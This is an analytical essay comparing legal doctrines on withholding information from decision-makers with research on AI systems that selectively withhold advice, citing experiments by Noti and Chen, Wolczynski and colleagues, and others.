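
### Bias before the file arrives

Some public defenders object that race has already affected a case by the time it reaches the prosecutor. In an invented example, equal numbers of people in two neighbourhoods carry illegal drugs, but police search four times as many people in the mostly Black one. They arrest 40 people there and 10 in the other. If a prosecutor who can't see race charges half of each group, she will charge 20 people from the mostly Black neighbourhood and five from the other, so the four-to-one disparity remains even though she treated every file alike.

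Supporters of the law mostly accept this. One told Route Fifty, in *County DA pilots race-blind charging algorithm* (2021), that police officers see people's race in the field, so charging is "really the only spot" for such a tool. Jeff Reisig, Yolo County's district attorney, called it "a start" in an interview with Poggio. This is a fair reply to the claim that the law is worthless because it leaves other bias in place, but it doesn't address the worry that blinding could make the overall result worse.

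That worry comes from the legal scholar Hannah Shaffer's study of 336,000 cases in North Carolina. Tambornino reports in *Justice without Sight?* that prosecutors who blamed racial disparities on bias had lower prison rates for Black defendants with criminal records than for similar white defendants. They seem to have been making up for unfairness earlier in the process, which they could not do without knowing defendants' race.

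California's prosecutors learn the suspect's race at the second evaluation, so they could still drop a charge to compensate for biased policing. But they would have to write down why, and in an office like Yolo's, a supervisor would then check whether the reason was racially neutral. This requirement discourages prosecutors from treating Black suspects more harshly, but it may also discourage them from treating Black suspects more leniently. Which effect is larger probably depends on the office.

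### Criminal records and job applications

"Ban the box" laws remove the question about convictions from job application forms. Employers can still ask later, usually after a first interview in New Jersey and after a conditional job offer in New York City. The idea is that an employer who has already met and liked an applicant will be less inclined to reject him automatically because of his record.

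The economist Amanda Agan and the legal scholar Sonja Starr tested the effect in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018). They sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in those two places, before and after the laws took effect. The applicants had names common among either Black or white Americans, and some had a felony conviction. Employers that asked about convictions were 63% more likely to call back an applicant without one, so the question had been keeping people with records out.

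Removing the question about convictions from job applications had the side effect of widening the racial gap in callbacks. At employers that had asked the question, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43% more afterward. Employers who couldn't see records seem to have guessed at them from race, which hurt Black applicants who had no record and could no longer say so on the form.

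The evidence on employment is less consistent than the evidence on callbacks. Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen found in 2020 that these laws reduced employment among young Black men without college degrees by 3.4 percentage points. When Anne Burton and David Wasser corrected errors in how that study had classified the laws, the result held up in the survey that Doleac and Hansen had mainly used, but not in a much larger one. Evan Rose found that Seattle's law had little effect on whether people with records found jobs, while Terry-Ann Craigie found that such laws helped them get public-sector jobs.

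Race-blind charging hides race so that it can't influence the decision, but these laws hide a different fact and leave race, or strong clues to it, visible. A gatekeeper who removes one fact therefore needs to consider what people will use instead.

### Forensic examiners

In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two years later, the psychologist Itiel Dror and his colleagues published an experiment in which they showed each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the same examiner had matched in a real case years before, but told them it was the pair the FBI had got wrong. Only one still called it a match. Three said the prints came from different people, and one couldn't decide.

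Dror and other researchers have since proposed a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner studies the mark from the crime scene and records its features before she sees the suspect's print. She may then revise her analysis within limits, but she has to record what she changed. This makes it harder for her to "find" features in a smudged mark just because they appear in the suspect's print.

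A fingerprint examiner needs to see the suspect's print, so the procedure only delays showing it to her. A confession may be good evidence of guilt, but it has no bearing on whether two prints look alike, so a case manager who knows the whole file can keep it from her altogether.

There is a good reason to hide a suspect's confession from the examiner who compares the prints, even if she would give it exactly the right weight. Suppose the prints alone are inconclusive, and she reports a match because she knows the suspect has confessed. The jury then hears about both the confession and the match, and treats them as independent evidence even though the match is partly based on the confession. Hiding the confession from her keeps the jury from counting it twice.

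### Doctors and patients

Therapeutic privilege lets a doctor withhold information about a risk from a patient when disclosing it would harm the patient. It is closer to ordinary paternalism than the other cases, because the person denied the information is deciding about his own body.

Jerry Canterbury was 19 when he had back surgery in 1959. His surgeon, William Spence, didn't tell him that it carried a risk of paralysis, which Spence put at about 1%. Canterbury fell from his hospital bed the next day and was soon paralysed from the waist down. Spence testified that mentioning the risk might frighten patients away from surgery they needed.

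In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court in Washington held that doctors must disclose the risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider important. The court let doctors withhold those risks from patients who would become too ill or distraught to decide rationally if told. But it rejected "the paternalistic notion" that a doctor may keep quiet because the patient might refuse treatment the doctor thinks is necessary.

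The UK Supreme Court reached a similar view in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would become stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not usually mention this risk because she thought most women would then ask for a caesarean section, which she didn't think was in their interests. The baby's shoulders became stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities. The judges allowed doctors to withhold information only if disclosure would seriously damage the patient's health, and they warned doctors not to use this exception to prevent a choice they disagreed with.

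Both courts thus rejected the argument that a fact can be withheld from patients because they might give it too much weight, though evidence law accepts that argument for jurors. Patients may well overreact to a 1% risk, but unlike jurors, they are deciding about their own care.

### Delay and denial

| Hidden fact | Who must decide | When that person learns it |
|---|---|---|
| A suspect's race | Prosecutor | Before the final charging decision |
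| An applicant's convictions | Employer | After an interview or offer, if he gets that far |
| A suspect's fingerprint | Forensic examiner | After she has recorded the features of the mark |
| A suspect's confession | Forensic examiner | Not before she reports her conclusion |
| A defendant's old conviction | Jury | Usually not before the verdict |
| A risk that it would seriously harm the patient to hear about | Patient | Not before treatment |

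Delaying a fact is usually less dangerous than withholding it permanently, because the decision-maker can still correct a mistake. If redaction hides the family connection in the bicycle case, the prosecutor will find it in the full file. Delay also gives researchers a first judgement to compare with the final one. California counties must collect data on changed decisions, including the suspects' race. If prosecutors often changed "dismiss" to "charge" after learning that a suspect was Black, but seldom did so for similar white suspects, researchers could see the pattern. A jury's verdict doesn't show what the jurors would have decided with the excluded evidence.

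But delaying information protects people only if the first judgement isn't final. Section 741 requires a second evaluation of every case, whatever the prosecutor first decided, but an employer doesn't reconsider applicants he never calls. If he guesses that a Black applicant with no convictions has a criminal record and rejects him, the law has in effect withheld the fact that would have helped the applicant. Similarly, a patient who is told about a risk only after an operation can't consider it when deciding whether to have the operation.

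Delaying disclosure is also a weak remedy when a fact should have no influence at all. If jurors reached a provisional verdict and then learned about the defendant's old conviction before voting again, the conviction could sway them almost as much as if they had known from the start. By that reasoning, California should never tell prosecutors a suspect's race. The state only delays disclosure because race is visible in much of the evidence prosecutors must see, such as photographs and video, and nobody has found a practical way to hide it.

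## How do AI systems decide what advice to withhold, and with what results?

An AI system that withholds some advice has to predict whether a person will decide better without it. In Noti and Chen's experiment, people who saw a risk score only when a policy estimated that it would help made better predictions than people who always saw one. They wrongly labelled fewer defendants as high-risk, but missed more of the defendants who later broke their release terms. Later systems also predict whether a person will accept the advice. A 2026 experiment suggests that withholding some advice changes how people respond to the rest.

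### When hiding good advice improves accuracy

Most of these systems work in the same order. For the pretrial official, the steps would be:

1. **Her answer.** She reads the file and enters her own judgement.
2. **The system's answer.** The system computes its own prediction.
3. **Her likely response.** A reliance model estimates what she will do if she sees that prediction, based for example on how confident she said she was.
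4. **Show or withhold.** The advice policy compares the results it expects with and without the advice, and shows the advice only if she should do better with it.

For simplicity, suppose she only has to say whether the defendant will break his release terms. If she and the system agree, the advice gives her no reason to change her answer. If they disagree, one of them is right. Let *q* be the chance that it is the system, *g* the chance that she accepts good advice (advice that is right) and *b* the chance that she accepts bad advice. Good advice corrects her mistake in *q* × *g* of these cases, and bad advice spoils her right answer in (1 − *q*) × *b* of them. The policy should therefore show the advice only if

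*q* × *g* > (1 − *q*) × *b*.

Suppose the system is right in 60% of its disagreements with a decision-maker, and she accepts its advice 50% of the time when it is right but 80% of the time when it is wrong.

| When they disagree | Share of cases | She ends up right without the advice | She ends up right with the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system is right | 60% | 0% | 60% × 0.5 = 30% |
| The official is right | 40% | 40% | 40% × 0.2 = 8% |
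| Total | 100% | 40% | 38% |

Showing the advice lowers the decision-maker's accuracy from 40% to 38%, so the policy hides it, even though the system is more likely to be right than she is.

A decision-maker might accept bad advice more often than good if the system's mistakes look plausible while its best predictions rest on patterns she can't see. Hiding advice that is probably right improves her accuracy only if she responds this way. If she accepts good and bad advice equally often, the system should show any advice that is more likely right than wrong, however rarely she follows it. If the advice is 90% likely to be right, hiding it helps only if she is more than nine times as likely to accept it when it is wrong than when it is right. Strong advice, like strong evidence in court, is therefore hard to exclude on grounds of accuracy.

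Besides withholding advice, another way to deal with bad responses to it is to have a person and an AI answer independently and a second person settle any disagreement. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares this scheme with giving people advice. If people are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 78% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the AI is right in about 60% of disagreements, as in the table. A second person would settle 70% of those disagreements correctly, which is far better than 38% or 40%. The advantage shrinks if some cases are hard for everyone, and somebody has to pay for the second person's time.

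### Noti and Chen's experiment

Noti and Chen showed each participant short descriptions of 50 real defendants. Participants estimated, in steps of ten percentage points, how likely each defendant was to be arrested again or miss court before trial. Participants made 54,800 predictions in all. Courts had released all the defendants, so the researchers knew whether each one had been arrested again or missed court.

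The advice policy predicted whether the person's estimate or the AI's would be closer to the outcome. It learned to do this from 6,250 predictions that 250 other people had made without advice. It did not model whether people would accept the advice, which is unnecessary if they accept good and bad advice equally often.

Noti and Chen scored each prediction by its error, the distance between the estimate and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the defendant broke his terms and 0 if he didn't. The linear score is 1 minus the error, and the quadratic score is 1 minus the square of the error. They also labeled any estimate above 30% high-risk. A false positive is a high-risk label for a defendant who kept to his terms, and a false negative is a low-risk label for one who broke them.

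| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Quadratic score | Linear score | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 0.560 | 53% | 36% |
| At random, about 30% of the time | 0.755 | 0.578 | 39% | 44% |
| Always | 0.770 | 0.578 | 38% | 42% |
| When the learned policy showed it | 0.781 | 0.622 | 23% | 51% |
| Only when it was closer to the outcome | 0.825 | 0.653 | 20% | 38% |

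The last row uses hindsight, which no real policy has, so it gives an upper limit for this way of choosing when to advise. The learned policy showed the algorithm's estimate in 37% of cases. In 74% of cases it correctly predicted whether that estimate was closer than the participant's, but it withheld about a third of the estimates that were closer.

People using the learned policy beat those who always saw the estimate on both scores. They did better than the algorithm on the linear score (about 0.60 for the algorithm) but worse on the quadratic score (0.80). The random condition shows that giving less advice doesn't produce this improvement on its own.

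The gain is larger on the linear score, but that score is less reliable because it can favor an inaccurate estimate. For a group of defendants who each have a 30% risk, the correct answer of 30% gets an average linear score of 0.58, while an answer of 0% gets 0.70. On the quadratic score, the correct answer does better, with 0.79 against 0.70. The learned policy's advantage over constant advice on the quadratic score was real but only about 0.01.

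### Fewer false positives, more false negatives

Compared with constant advice, the learned policy cut false positives from 38% to 23% but raised false negatives from 42% to 51%. Among 1,000 defendants, of whom 300 would break their terms (close to the share in the data), about 106 fewer people would be wrongly labelled high-risk and 29 more wrongly labelled low-risk. Total mistakes would fall, but a court that considered a false negative more than about 3.7 times as bad as a false positive would prefer constant advice.

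The change also differed by race. False positives fell for both groups, from 46% to 32% for Black defendants and from 30% to 13% for white defendants. False negatives rose significantly only for Black defendants, from 39% to 50%. Participants were still harsher on Black defendants overall, whether they used the learned policy or always saw the estimate.

The shift towards leniency may have arisen because the policy was trained to predict whether the participant's or the algorithm's estimate would be closer to the outcome. Most defendants kept to their terms, so the lower estimate was usually closer. Suppose the algorithm correctly estimates a defendant's risk at 40%. If the participant says 60%, the algorithm will be closer whenever the defendant complies, which happens 60% of the time, so the policy learns to show its estimate. If the participant says 20%, the participant will be closer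 equally often, so the policy learns to hide the estimate. The policy therefore corrects participants who are too harsh but lets those who are too lenient label the defendant low-risk.

A policy trained to predict the average reduction in squared error would show the estimate to both participants. The shift may therefore come from this training target rather than from selective advice in general.

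Accuracy scores alone can miss such changes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that AI recommendations shifted people's decision thresholds even when their overall performance stayed the same. Expertise helped people tell cases apart but didn't prevent this shift. An agency testing an advice policy would need to count each kind of error separately.

### Stronger responses to scarcer advice

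Participants who always saw the algorithm's estimate adopted it exactly in about 30% of the cases where it differed from their own. Participants under the learned policy did so in almost three-quarters of the cases where they saw it. Wording could explain some of this difference, because participants under the learned policy read that their prediction was "likely to have high error". But participants in the random condition saw a neutral message and still adopted 68% of the estimates.

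In the random condition, people who saw fewer estimates also tended to follow them more, though the correlation was modest (−0.23). Noti and Chen call this the scarcity effect. They suspect that people get used to frequent advice and value rare advice more, but their experiment doesn't test that explanation. Following advice more also helps only if the policy shows the right advice.

Noti and Chen found some evidence that people don't learn less from selective advice. With the learned policy, participants' first predictions were at least as close to the outcome as the algorithm's in 62% of cases, compared with 58% for those who always saw its estimate and 52% for those who never did. However, the algorithm never estimated a risk of zero, so someone who answered 0% for every defendant would have scored roughly 70% on this measure. Participants' first predictions improved only slightly when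 Noti and Chen scored them against what defendants did.

Constant advice seemed to make people imitate the algorithm. Participants who never saw its estimates predicted zero risk about 10% of the time, and those using the learned policy did so 11% of the time. Those who always saw the estimates almost never predicted zero, although participants' zero predictions were more accurate than their predictions on average.

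### Adding a reliance model

In *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) model a person who makes a series of decisions and follows each piece of advice with some probability, called the adherence level. At each step, the system can recommend an action or leave the person alone. In one version, every recommendation carries a fixed penalty, so the system gives advice only where the expected gain over leaving the person alone is at least as large as the penalty. A user could choose a higher penalty to get less advice.

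A reliance model can change the content of advice as well as its timing. For example, a navigation system's best route might save a driver 20 minutes but look so odd that she would take it only 20% of the time. A familiar route would save 10 minutes, and she would take it 80% of the time. Recommending the best route would save four minutes on average, and recommending the familiar one would save eight. A system built to maximize the average time saved would recommend the familiar route, and the driver would never learn about the faster one.

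Reliance models usually take a person's confidence as input. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 disagreements between an AI and 27 participants who had rated their confidence on a five-point scale. Participants were less likely to adopt the AI's answer when they were more confident (odds ratio 0.58). If that ratio applies to each point on the scale, someone with a 50% chance of accepting advice at one confidence level would have about a 37% chance one point higher. Confidence predicts acceptance fairly well, but it doesn't show whether the person is right to be confident.

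Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, used a simple cut-off, withholding advice if the expert was more likely to reject it than accept it. Their later adviser weighs the possible benefit against the time the expert spends on a disagreement. If both kinds of error are equally bad, its rule amounts to showing advice only when

*p* × (2*q* − 1) > *α*,

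where *p* is the chance that she accepts the advice, *q* is again the chance that it is right, and *α* is the cost of one disagreement, measured in wrong decisions. Suppose the advice is 95% likely to be right, she has a 40% chance of accepting it, and *α* is 0.1, so that ten disagreements cost as much as one wrong decision. The left side is 0.36, and the later adviser shows the advice, whereas the 2022 version would have hidden it. If her chance of accepting were only 10%, both would hide it.

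In this model, whether the expert accepts advice depends on how confident she and the system are, and not separately on whether the advice is right. Therefore, when the rule hides advice that is, by its estimate, more likely right than wrong, it does so only to save her time, not to protect her accuracy.

In its final check, this adviser estimates *q* from the details of the case but ignores the expert's own answer, which is also evidence. Suppose the details make the system's answer 70% likely to be right, but an expert who is right nine times out of ten disagrees. If her errors are unrelated to those details, the odds that the system is right are 70 × 10 to 30 × 90, a probability of about 21%. An adviser that still used 70% would advise her too often.

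Wolczynski and colleagues tested their later adviser on simulated experts. In one test, a doctor recognised heart disease in only 60% of the younger patients who had it but correctly diagnosed 95% of other patients, and a miss cost three times as much as a false alarm. The adviser prevented 70% of the doctor's misses, compared with 26% for a conventional system that always gave advice. False alarms rose to about five times their original number and total errors increased by 18%, but the overall cost still fell because each miss cost more. This shift from misses to false alarms is the reverse of the one in Noti and Chen's experiment, and here the designers chose it by setting the cost of each error.

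The same test suggests that the adviser interrupted too often. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, advice to diagnose the disease has to be right about 25% of the time to do as much good as harm. Among older patients, only 15% of the advice that contradicted the doctor was right, and results for that group got slightly worse.

Giacchetta and colleagues model error rates instead of acceptance. They give each past case to at least two people, one who sees the extra information and one who doesn't, and train models to predict how often people will err in each condition. This captures any effect on accuracy, not just acceptance or rejection, but it describes the average person rather than a particular expert. They also prove that a policy based on poor estimates can do worse than never showing the information, though only by a limited amount.

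In the two user studies, the learned policy did better on some tasks than letting people choose when to see the information, and about as well on others. People may have followed the information less when it appeared automatically than when they asked for it. If so, an agency that takes this choice away from its staff could lose some of the benefit of good timing.

### Effects on attention and further inquiry

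Advice can also affect how people respond to later advice. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, simulated someone who was always right in familiar situations but right only 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. Each unnecessary piece of advice made this person less likely to listen to the next. A policy that mostly withheld advice in familiar situations led to 91% correct decisions, compared with 85% for constant advice and 77% for none. When the simulated person was right only 80% of the time in familiar situations, the best policy was to give advice every time. Steyvers and Mayer assumed that the advice was never wrong, and they did not test their model on real users.

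Their policy withholds advice when the person would be right without it, to save her attention for cases where she needs help. It does not assume that she would misuse the advice.

In other settings, advice can make people stop looking for evidence. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) analyses decision-makers who can pay for more information after seeing an AI's advice. Suppose a doctor thinks a disease is 50% likely, and a test would let her diagnose it correctly 95% of the time. A correct diagnosis is worth $100 and the test costs $20, so she orders it. If AI advice had already made her 80% sure, the test would add only $15 in expected value, and she would skip it. Her accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, even though she has weighed the advice correctly and made a sensible choice about cost. A reliance model that predicts only whether she accepts the advice would not capture this effect.

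### The 2026 abstention experiment

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how withholding some advice affects people's response to later advice. They recruited 600 people online and analysed the 455 who passed their checks. Each participant made eight personal finance decisions, such as how to invest $5,000, and could change each answer after seeing the AI's response. Every question had two good options, and the AI recommended only good ones. Participants never found out whether they had been right.

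One group of 213 people received advice on every question. The other 242 saw "No advice available" on two questions chosen at random from questions three to six. On the last two questions, the AI advised everyone to switch to a good option they had not picked.

| Participants | Measure | Advice every time | Some advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | Accepted advice, last two questions | 38% | 53% |
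| Self-rated experts | Right in the end, questions 3–6 | 85% | 82% |
| Self-rated experts | Right in the end, last two questions | 78% | 87% |
| Everyone else | Accepted advice, last two questions | 73% | 68% |
| Everyone else | Right in the end, questions 3–6 | 93% | 84% |
| Everyone else | Right in the end, last two questions | 90% | 85% |

The "experts" were the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, and they needed no professional qualification. Their confidence seems to have mattered more than their ability, because accuracy on the early questions did not predict how people responded to withholding. The drop in acceptance among everyone else could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' responses probably isn't (*p* = 0.016).

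Withholding advice mostly stopped the self-rated experts from losing interest in it. Among those whose first answer was wrong, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% over the session when they received advice every time. When the system withheld some advice, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%.

Wolczynski and colleagues think that constant advice wears confident people out because they have to keep comparing it with their own judgement. Self-rated experts reported half a point less mental effort on a five-point scale when the system withheld some advice. But in the statistical analysis, this reduction accounted for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points by which acceptance rose. Withholding advice also did not significantly raise the self-rated experts' confidence in the AI's recommendations, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that scarce advice seems more valuable.

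Some evidence suggests that professionals experience similar fatigue. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a field study of radiologists by Sarah Lebovitz and others. In two of the three departments, radiologists stopped using AI results because they found it too demanding to work out how the results fitted with their own readings.

The random withholding also lowered some participants' accuracy, because all the withheld advice was good. Across the last six questions, self-rated experts were right about equally often in both groups (84% with some advice withheld and 83% without). Everyone else was right 84% of the time with withholding and 92% without. A useful policy would mostly withhold bad advice, so it would reduce accuracy less. Still, these figures suggest that the same policy could suit confident staff and harm people who depend on the system.

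### What people may infer from a blank screen

Wolczynski and colleagues told participants in the withholding group that the AI would give recommendations "only when they would be highly valuable to you". Participants who believed this had good reason to take missing advice as a sign that their answers were fine. But advice was withheld at random, so its absence didn't indicate whether an answer was right, and about 27% of the group's first answers to questions three to six were wrong.

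If a policy works, missing advice carries information. In Noti and Chen's experiment, participants using the learned policy made first predictions at least as good as the algorithm's in about 62% of all cases, and in 79% of the cases where the policy withheld the algorithm's estimate. A participant who understood the policy could therefore have become more confident whenever no advice appeared. But they couldn't have used this inference to change the prediction, because participants who received no advice went straight to the next defendant.

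Wolczynski and colleagues warn that if nobody explains why advice is missing, people may take its absence as a failure, a sign of incompetence or an arbitrary choice. A general explanation may not be enough if one policy withholds advice for several reasons. A system that takes into account the downsides of disagreeing with an official may withhold advice because she is probably right, or because she is probably wrong but unlikely to change her mind. If she always takes missing advice as approval, she will become more confident in some of the cases where the system has estimated that she is wrong.

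## Which of the law's justifications apply to AI curation?

Of the law's reasons for excluding evidence, saving people's time applies most easily to AI advice. Preventing errors is a good reason to hide weak advice that people greatly overrate, but people also reject a lot of good advice, and hiding advice can't help with that. The other three reasons mostly support different policies from the ones researchers have built. Courts are also much more willing to keep evidence from jurors than from judges, and a doctor or pretrial official is in some ways more like a judge than a juror.

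### Errors in weighing advice

Under the overweighting test, hiding evidence brings people nearer the truth only if they exaggerate its weight by a factor larger than the weight it deserves. Suppose an official thinks a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court, and a program can then show her either a weak or a strong warning, both of which she exaggerates. The weak warning appears for 30% of defendants who miss court and 20% of those who attend, so it should multiply her odds by 1.5. The strong warning appears for 45% and 5% of these groups, so it should multiply her odds by 9.

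| | Weak warning | Strong warning |
|---|---|---|
| Factor it deserves | 1.5 | 9 |
| Factor she uses | 6 | 18 |
| Her estimate if the system hides it | 20% | 20% |
| Correct estimate | 27% | 69% |
| Her estimate if she sees it | 60% | 82% |

The system should hide the weak warning, because her estimate is 7 points too low without it and 33 points too high with it. It should show the strong warning, because her estimate is 49 points too low without it and only 13 points too high with it. She would have to treat the strong warning as worth more than 81 for hiding it to pass the test.

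Designers of AI systems can apply this test better than a judge can. They can check how often each warning turns out to be right and compare an official's estimates before and after she sees it, whereas a jury announces only its verdict. But the designers' data are also incomplete, because nobody finds out whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have come to court.

The test does not support withholding advice that people underrate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found frequent under-reliance. Their 240 participants judged used-car prices with help from an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications and was right 75% of the time. Participants rejected correct advice in 20.8% of trials and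 wrong advice in 9.7%, so they would have made fewer mistakes by accepting all the advice.

Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs and from the specifications separately. When the two conclusions agreed, people followed the combined advice more, although the researchers had designed the trials so that agreement did not indicate accuracy. When the conclusions conflicted, seeing them made no difference. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate conclusions only when they conflict. In their experiment, this would have hidden nothing relevant, much as redacting race hides nothing relevant in a bicycle theft case. In a real system, agreement may well indicate that the advice is right, so designers would need to measure whether it does before hiding it.

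*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence of over-reliance. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked questions that their AI almost always got wrong. The last two columns of the table show the share of questions participants declined to answer in four of the experiments.

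| How participants got AI advice | Money at stake | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| By asking a live system | No | 36% | 6% |
| By asking, with wrong answers prepared in advance | No | 44% | 3% |
| By asking | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| Automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% |

In the remaining experiment, when no money was at stake, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from about 30 to 76. Some more capable models got most of the questions right, so the experiments measure how people respond to bad answers, not how often AI systems give them. Letting people choose when to ask for advice did not protect them. Hiding the AI's answers would have helped these participants, but a system could have done so only if it could tell that those answers were probably wrong.

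### Incentives without opposing sides

Rules such as the ban on hearsay give each side in a trial a reason to bring better evidence. But a pretrial official usually gets a defendant's score from one tool, and hiding that score in one case doesn't lead anyone to produce a better one.

The company that sells the tool does respond to incentives. An agency could refuse to show any of the tool's scores until the company had shown that the tool was accurate on local cases, much as Rule 702 requires a party to show that its expert used reliable methods. This would be a good use of exclusion, but it applies to the whole tool, whereas under an advice policy, scores are shown or withheld case by case.

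Case-by-case rules may also create bad incentives. Koralus (2025) warns in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* that when a central system uses fixed criteria to decide what people see, others will try to exploit those criteria, as businesses already do with search engines. If defence lawyers learned that a certain phrase in the file made the system hide high scores, they would start using the phrase.

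Bentham's argument for letting people see everything is also stronger here than in court, because an official, unlike a juror, can often call an employer or look up another record and find out that a piece of advice is misleading.

### Fairness and the balance of errors

Criminal courts openly prefer acquitting the guilty to convicting the innocent. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1970 that the Constitution requires proof of guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, which reduces wrongful convictions but lets more guilty people go free. Lewis (1989), in *Proof and Prejudice*, argues that rules of evidence must respect the same preference. He concludes that Rule 403 is unconstitutional in federal criminal cases because it favours admitting prejudicial evidence and so makes wrongful convictions more likely.

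The designers of an advice policy can build in such a preference by giving each kind of error its own weight. If they don't, training may change the balance between errors as a side effect, as it did in Noti and Chen's experiment. Some courts might welcome a shift towards leniency, but they should choose it deliberately and decide how much extra risk to the public to accept.

The film experiments raise a different concern about fairness. A juror who isn't sure that a defendant is guilty must vote to acquit, so jurors' willingness to say "I don't know" protects the defendant. If AI advice made jurors less willing to admit doubt, it could remove some of that protection. This would be a reason to withhold the advice from anyone who applies a burden of proof, perhaps even if it made their decisions slightly more accurate overall. The film questions had no comparable default answer, so the size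 of the effect in a trial could be quite different.

Fairness also favours treating similar people alike. Rule 404 bars the same use of past crimes against every defendant it covers. A policy that predicts accuracy case by case might hide one man's score and show another's, even though both have an old burglary conviction. The official could still read about both convictions in the files. If designers think it unfair to judge people by a particular fact, they should remove it from every case, as California does with race in the first charging evaluation.

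### Keeping skills and independent judgement

Attorney-client privilege makes some verdicts less accurate so that people will speak freely to their lawyers. The closest argument for AI curation is that withholding advice from people some of the time will keep them able to work without it. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, warns that specialists who always defer to an AI may lose the ability to check it or to cope when it performs badly. Koralus worries more broadly that people who see every choice through a system's model of the world will have fewer chances to discover where the model is wrong.

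A policy designed to protect staff's skill would hide different advice than a policy designed to improve today's decisions. Suppose an agency's staff make 1,000 decisions a month and are right 70% of the time without advice and 80% of the time with it. If the agency hides the advice in 100 randomly chosen cases each month so that staff can practise, it should expect ten more wrong decisions a month, and the people harmed by those decisions get nothing from the practice.

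Staff could practise on old cases instead. They would also learn at once whether they were right, which often doesn't happen in ordinary work. Wolczynski and colleagues note that doctors frequently never hear how their diagnoses turned out. A court has no similar way to encourage clients to speak frankly with their lawyers while still letting jurors hear what was said, so this reason for withholding information is weaker for AI advice than for privilege.

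### Time and attention

A judge can refuse to hear a tenth witness to the same crash without doubting the jurors' ability, and an AI system's designers can have it leave out repetitive advice without doubting the user's. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research on clinical decision support in which large numbers of recommendations caused alert fatigue, so that clinicians accepted far fewer of them. If a program sends a doctor 60 alerts a day and 50 repeat what is already on the chart, removing those 50 may help her notice the other ten, even though she might have judged all 60 correctly with enough time.

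Saving the doctor's time doesn't justify putting the alerts permanently out of reach. The program can move the 50 alerts to a list that she can open when she wants, and the list takes almost none of her time if she doesn't open it. A designer who also locks the list must have another reason, usually a belief that she would misuse the alerts, and needs evidence for that belief.

### Jurors, judges and professionals

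Rules of evidence formally bind a judge who decides a case without a jury, but *Binding Hercules* (2023) explains that courts often relax them, sometimes admitting evidence "for what it is worth". In *In the Matter of Gabriel Lasala* (2021), a federal judge in Louisiana refused to exclude an exhibit and added that Rule 403 doesn't apply to trials without a jury, citing a 1981 appeal decision. The usual reasoning is that a judge who can recognise an improper inference can also avoid making it.

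A system that hides relevant advice from a doctor or pretrial official therefore treats a trained professional more like a juror than a judge. But legal practice isn't a reliable guide to what professionals can handle. In Wistrich and colleagues' experiments, judges often failed to ignore evidence they had themselves ruled inadmissible. It seems better to ask what mistakes a particular group makes with a particular kind of advice.

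Experienced professionals often seem to trust AI advice too little. Wolczynski and colleagues describe a study in which experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while wrong advice misled novices more easily. They also cite research in which professional forecasters gave algorithms less weight than lay people did and made less accurate forecasts as a result. Hiding advice to prevent over-reliance therefore makes more sense for novices. But mistakenly hiding good advice also harms novices more, because they are less able to manage without it.

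### Philosophers on paternalism by software

*Epistemic Paternalism Online* (Castro, Pham and Rubel 2020) argues that some curation by software is permissible even when users don't want it. It defines epistemic paternalism as acting to improve someone's beliefs regardless of their wishes. This is broader than Ahlstrom-Vij's definition because the act need not restrict the person's inquiry. The paper treats such an act as permissible if nobody it affects could reasonably reject it.

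Their main example is Click-Gap, a measure Facebook introduced in 2019. It lowered the news feed ranking of websites that got a lot of traffic from Facebook and little from anywhere else, which is often a sign of poor content. Castro and colleagues defend it because Facebook was open about its campaign against fake news, users could still post and follow whatever they liked, and false stories about subjects such as vaccines cause serious harm. They contrast it with a 2012 experiment in which Facebook secretly filtered cheerful or gloomy posts from users' feeds to see how their moods would change. They think the experiment was wrong because it used 689,003 people for research without giving them a chance to refuse.

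An agency that announced its advice policy and let staff open what it hid would act much as Facebook did with Click-Gap. If the agency secretly varied what staff could see to collect data for a reliance model, it would be closer to Facebook's 2012 experiment. But Castro and colleagues can largely dismiss the objections of fake-news publishers, because those publishers mislead their readers. A defendant has a much stronger complaint if the system hides his low risk score and the official then keeps him in jail.

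Lange defends a total-evidence view, on which people should add the verdict of a more reliable AI to their own reasons, against a view on which the verdict should replace those reasons. On Lange's view, people should normally defer to a system with a good record, but not if the question lies outside the area in which it has proved reliable, there is evidence that it is biased or keeps making mistakes, an equally reliable authority disagrees, or they have evidence that the system probably didn't use.

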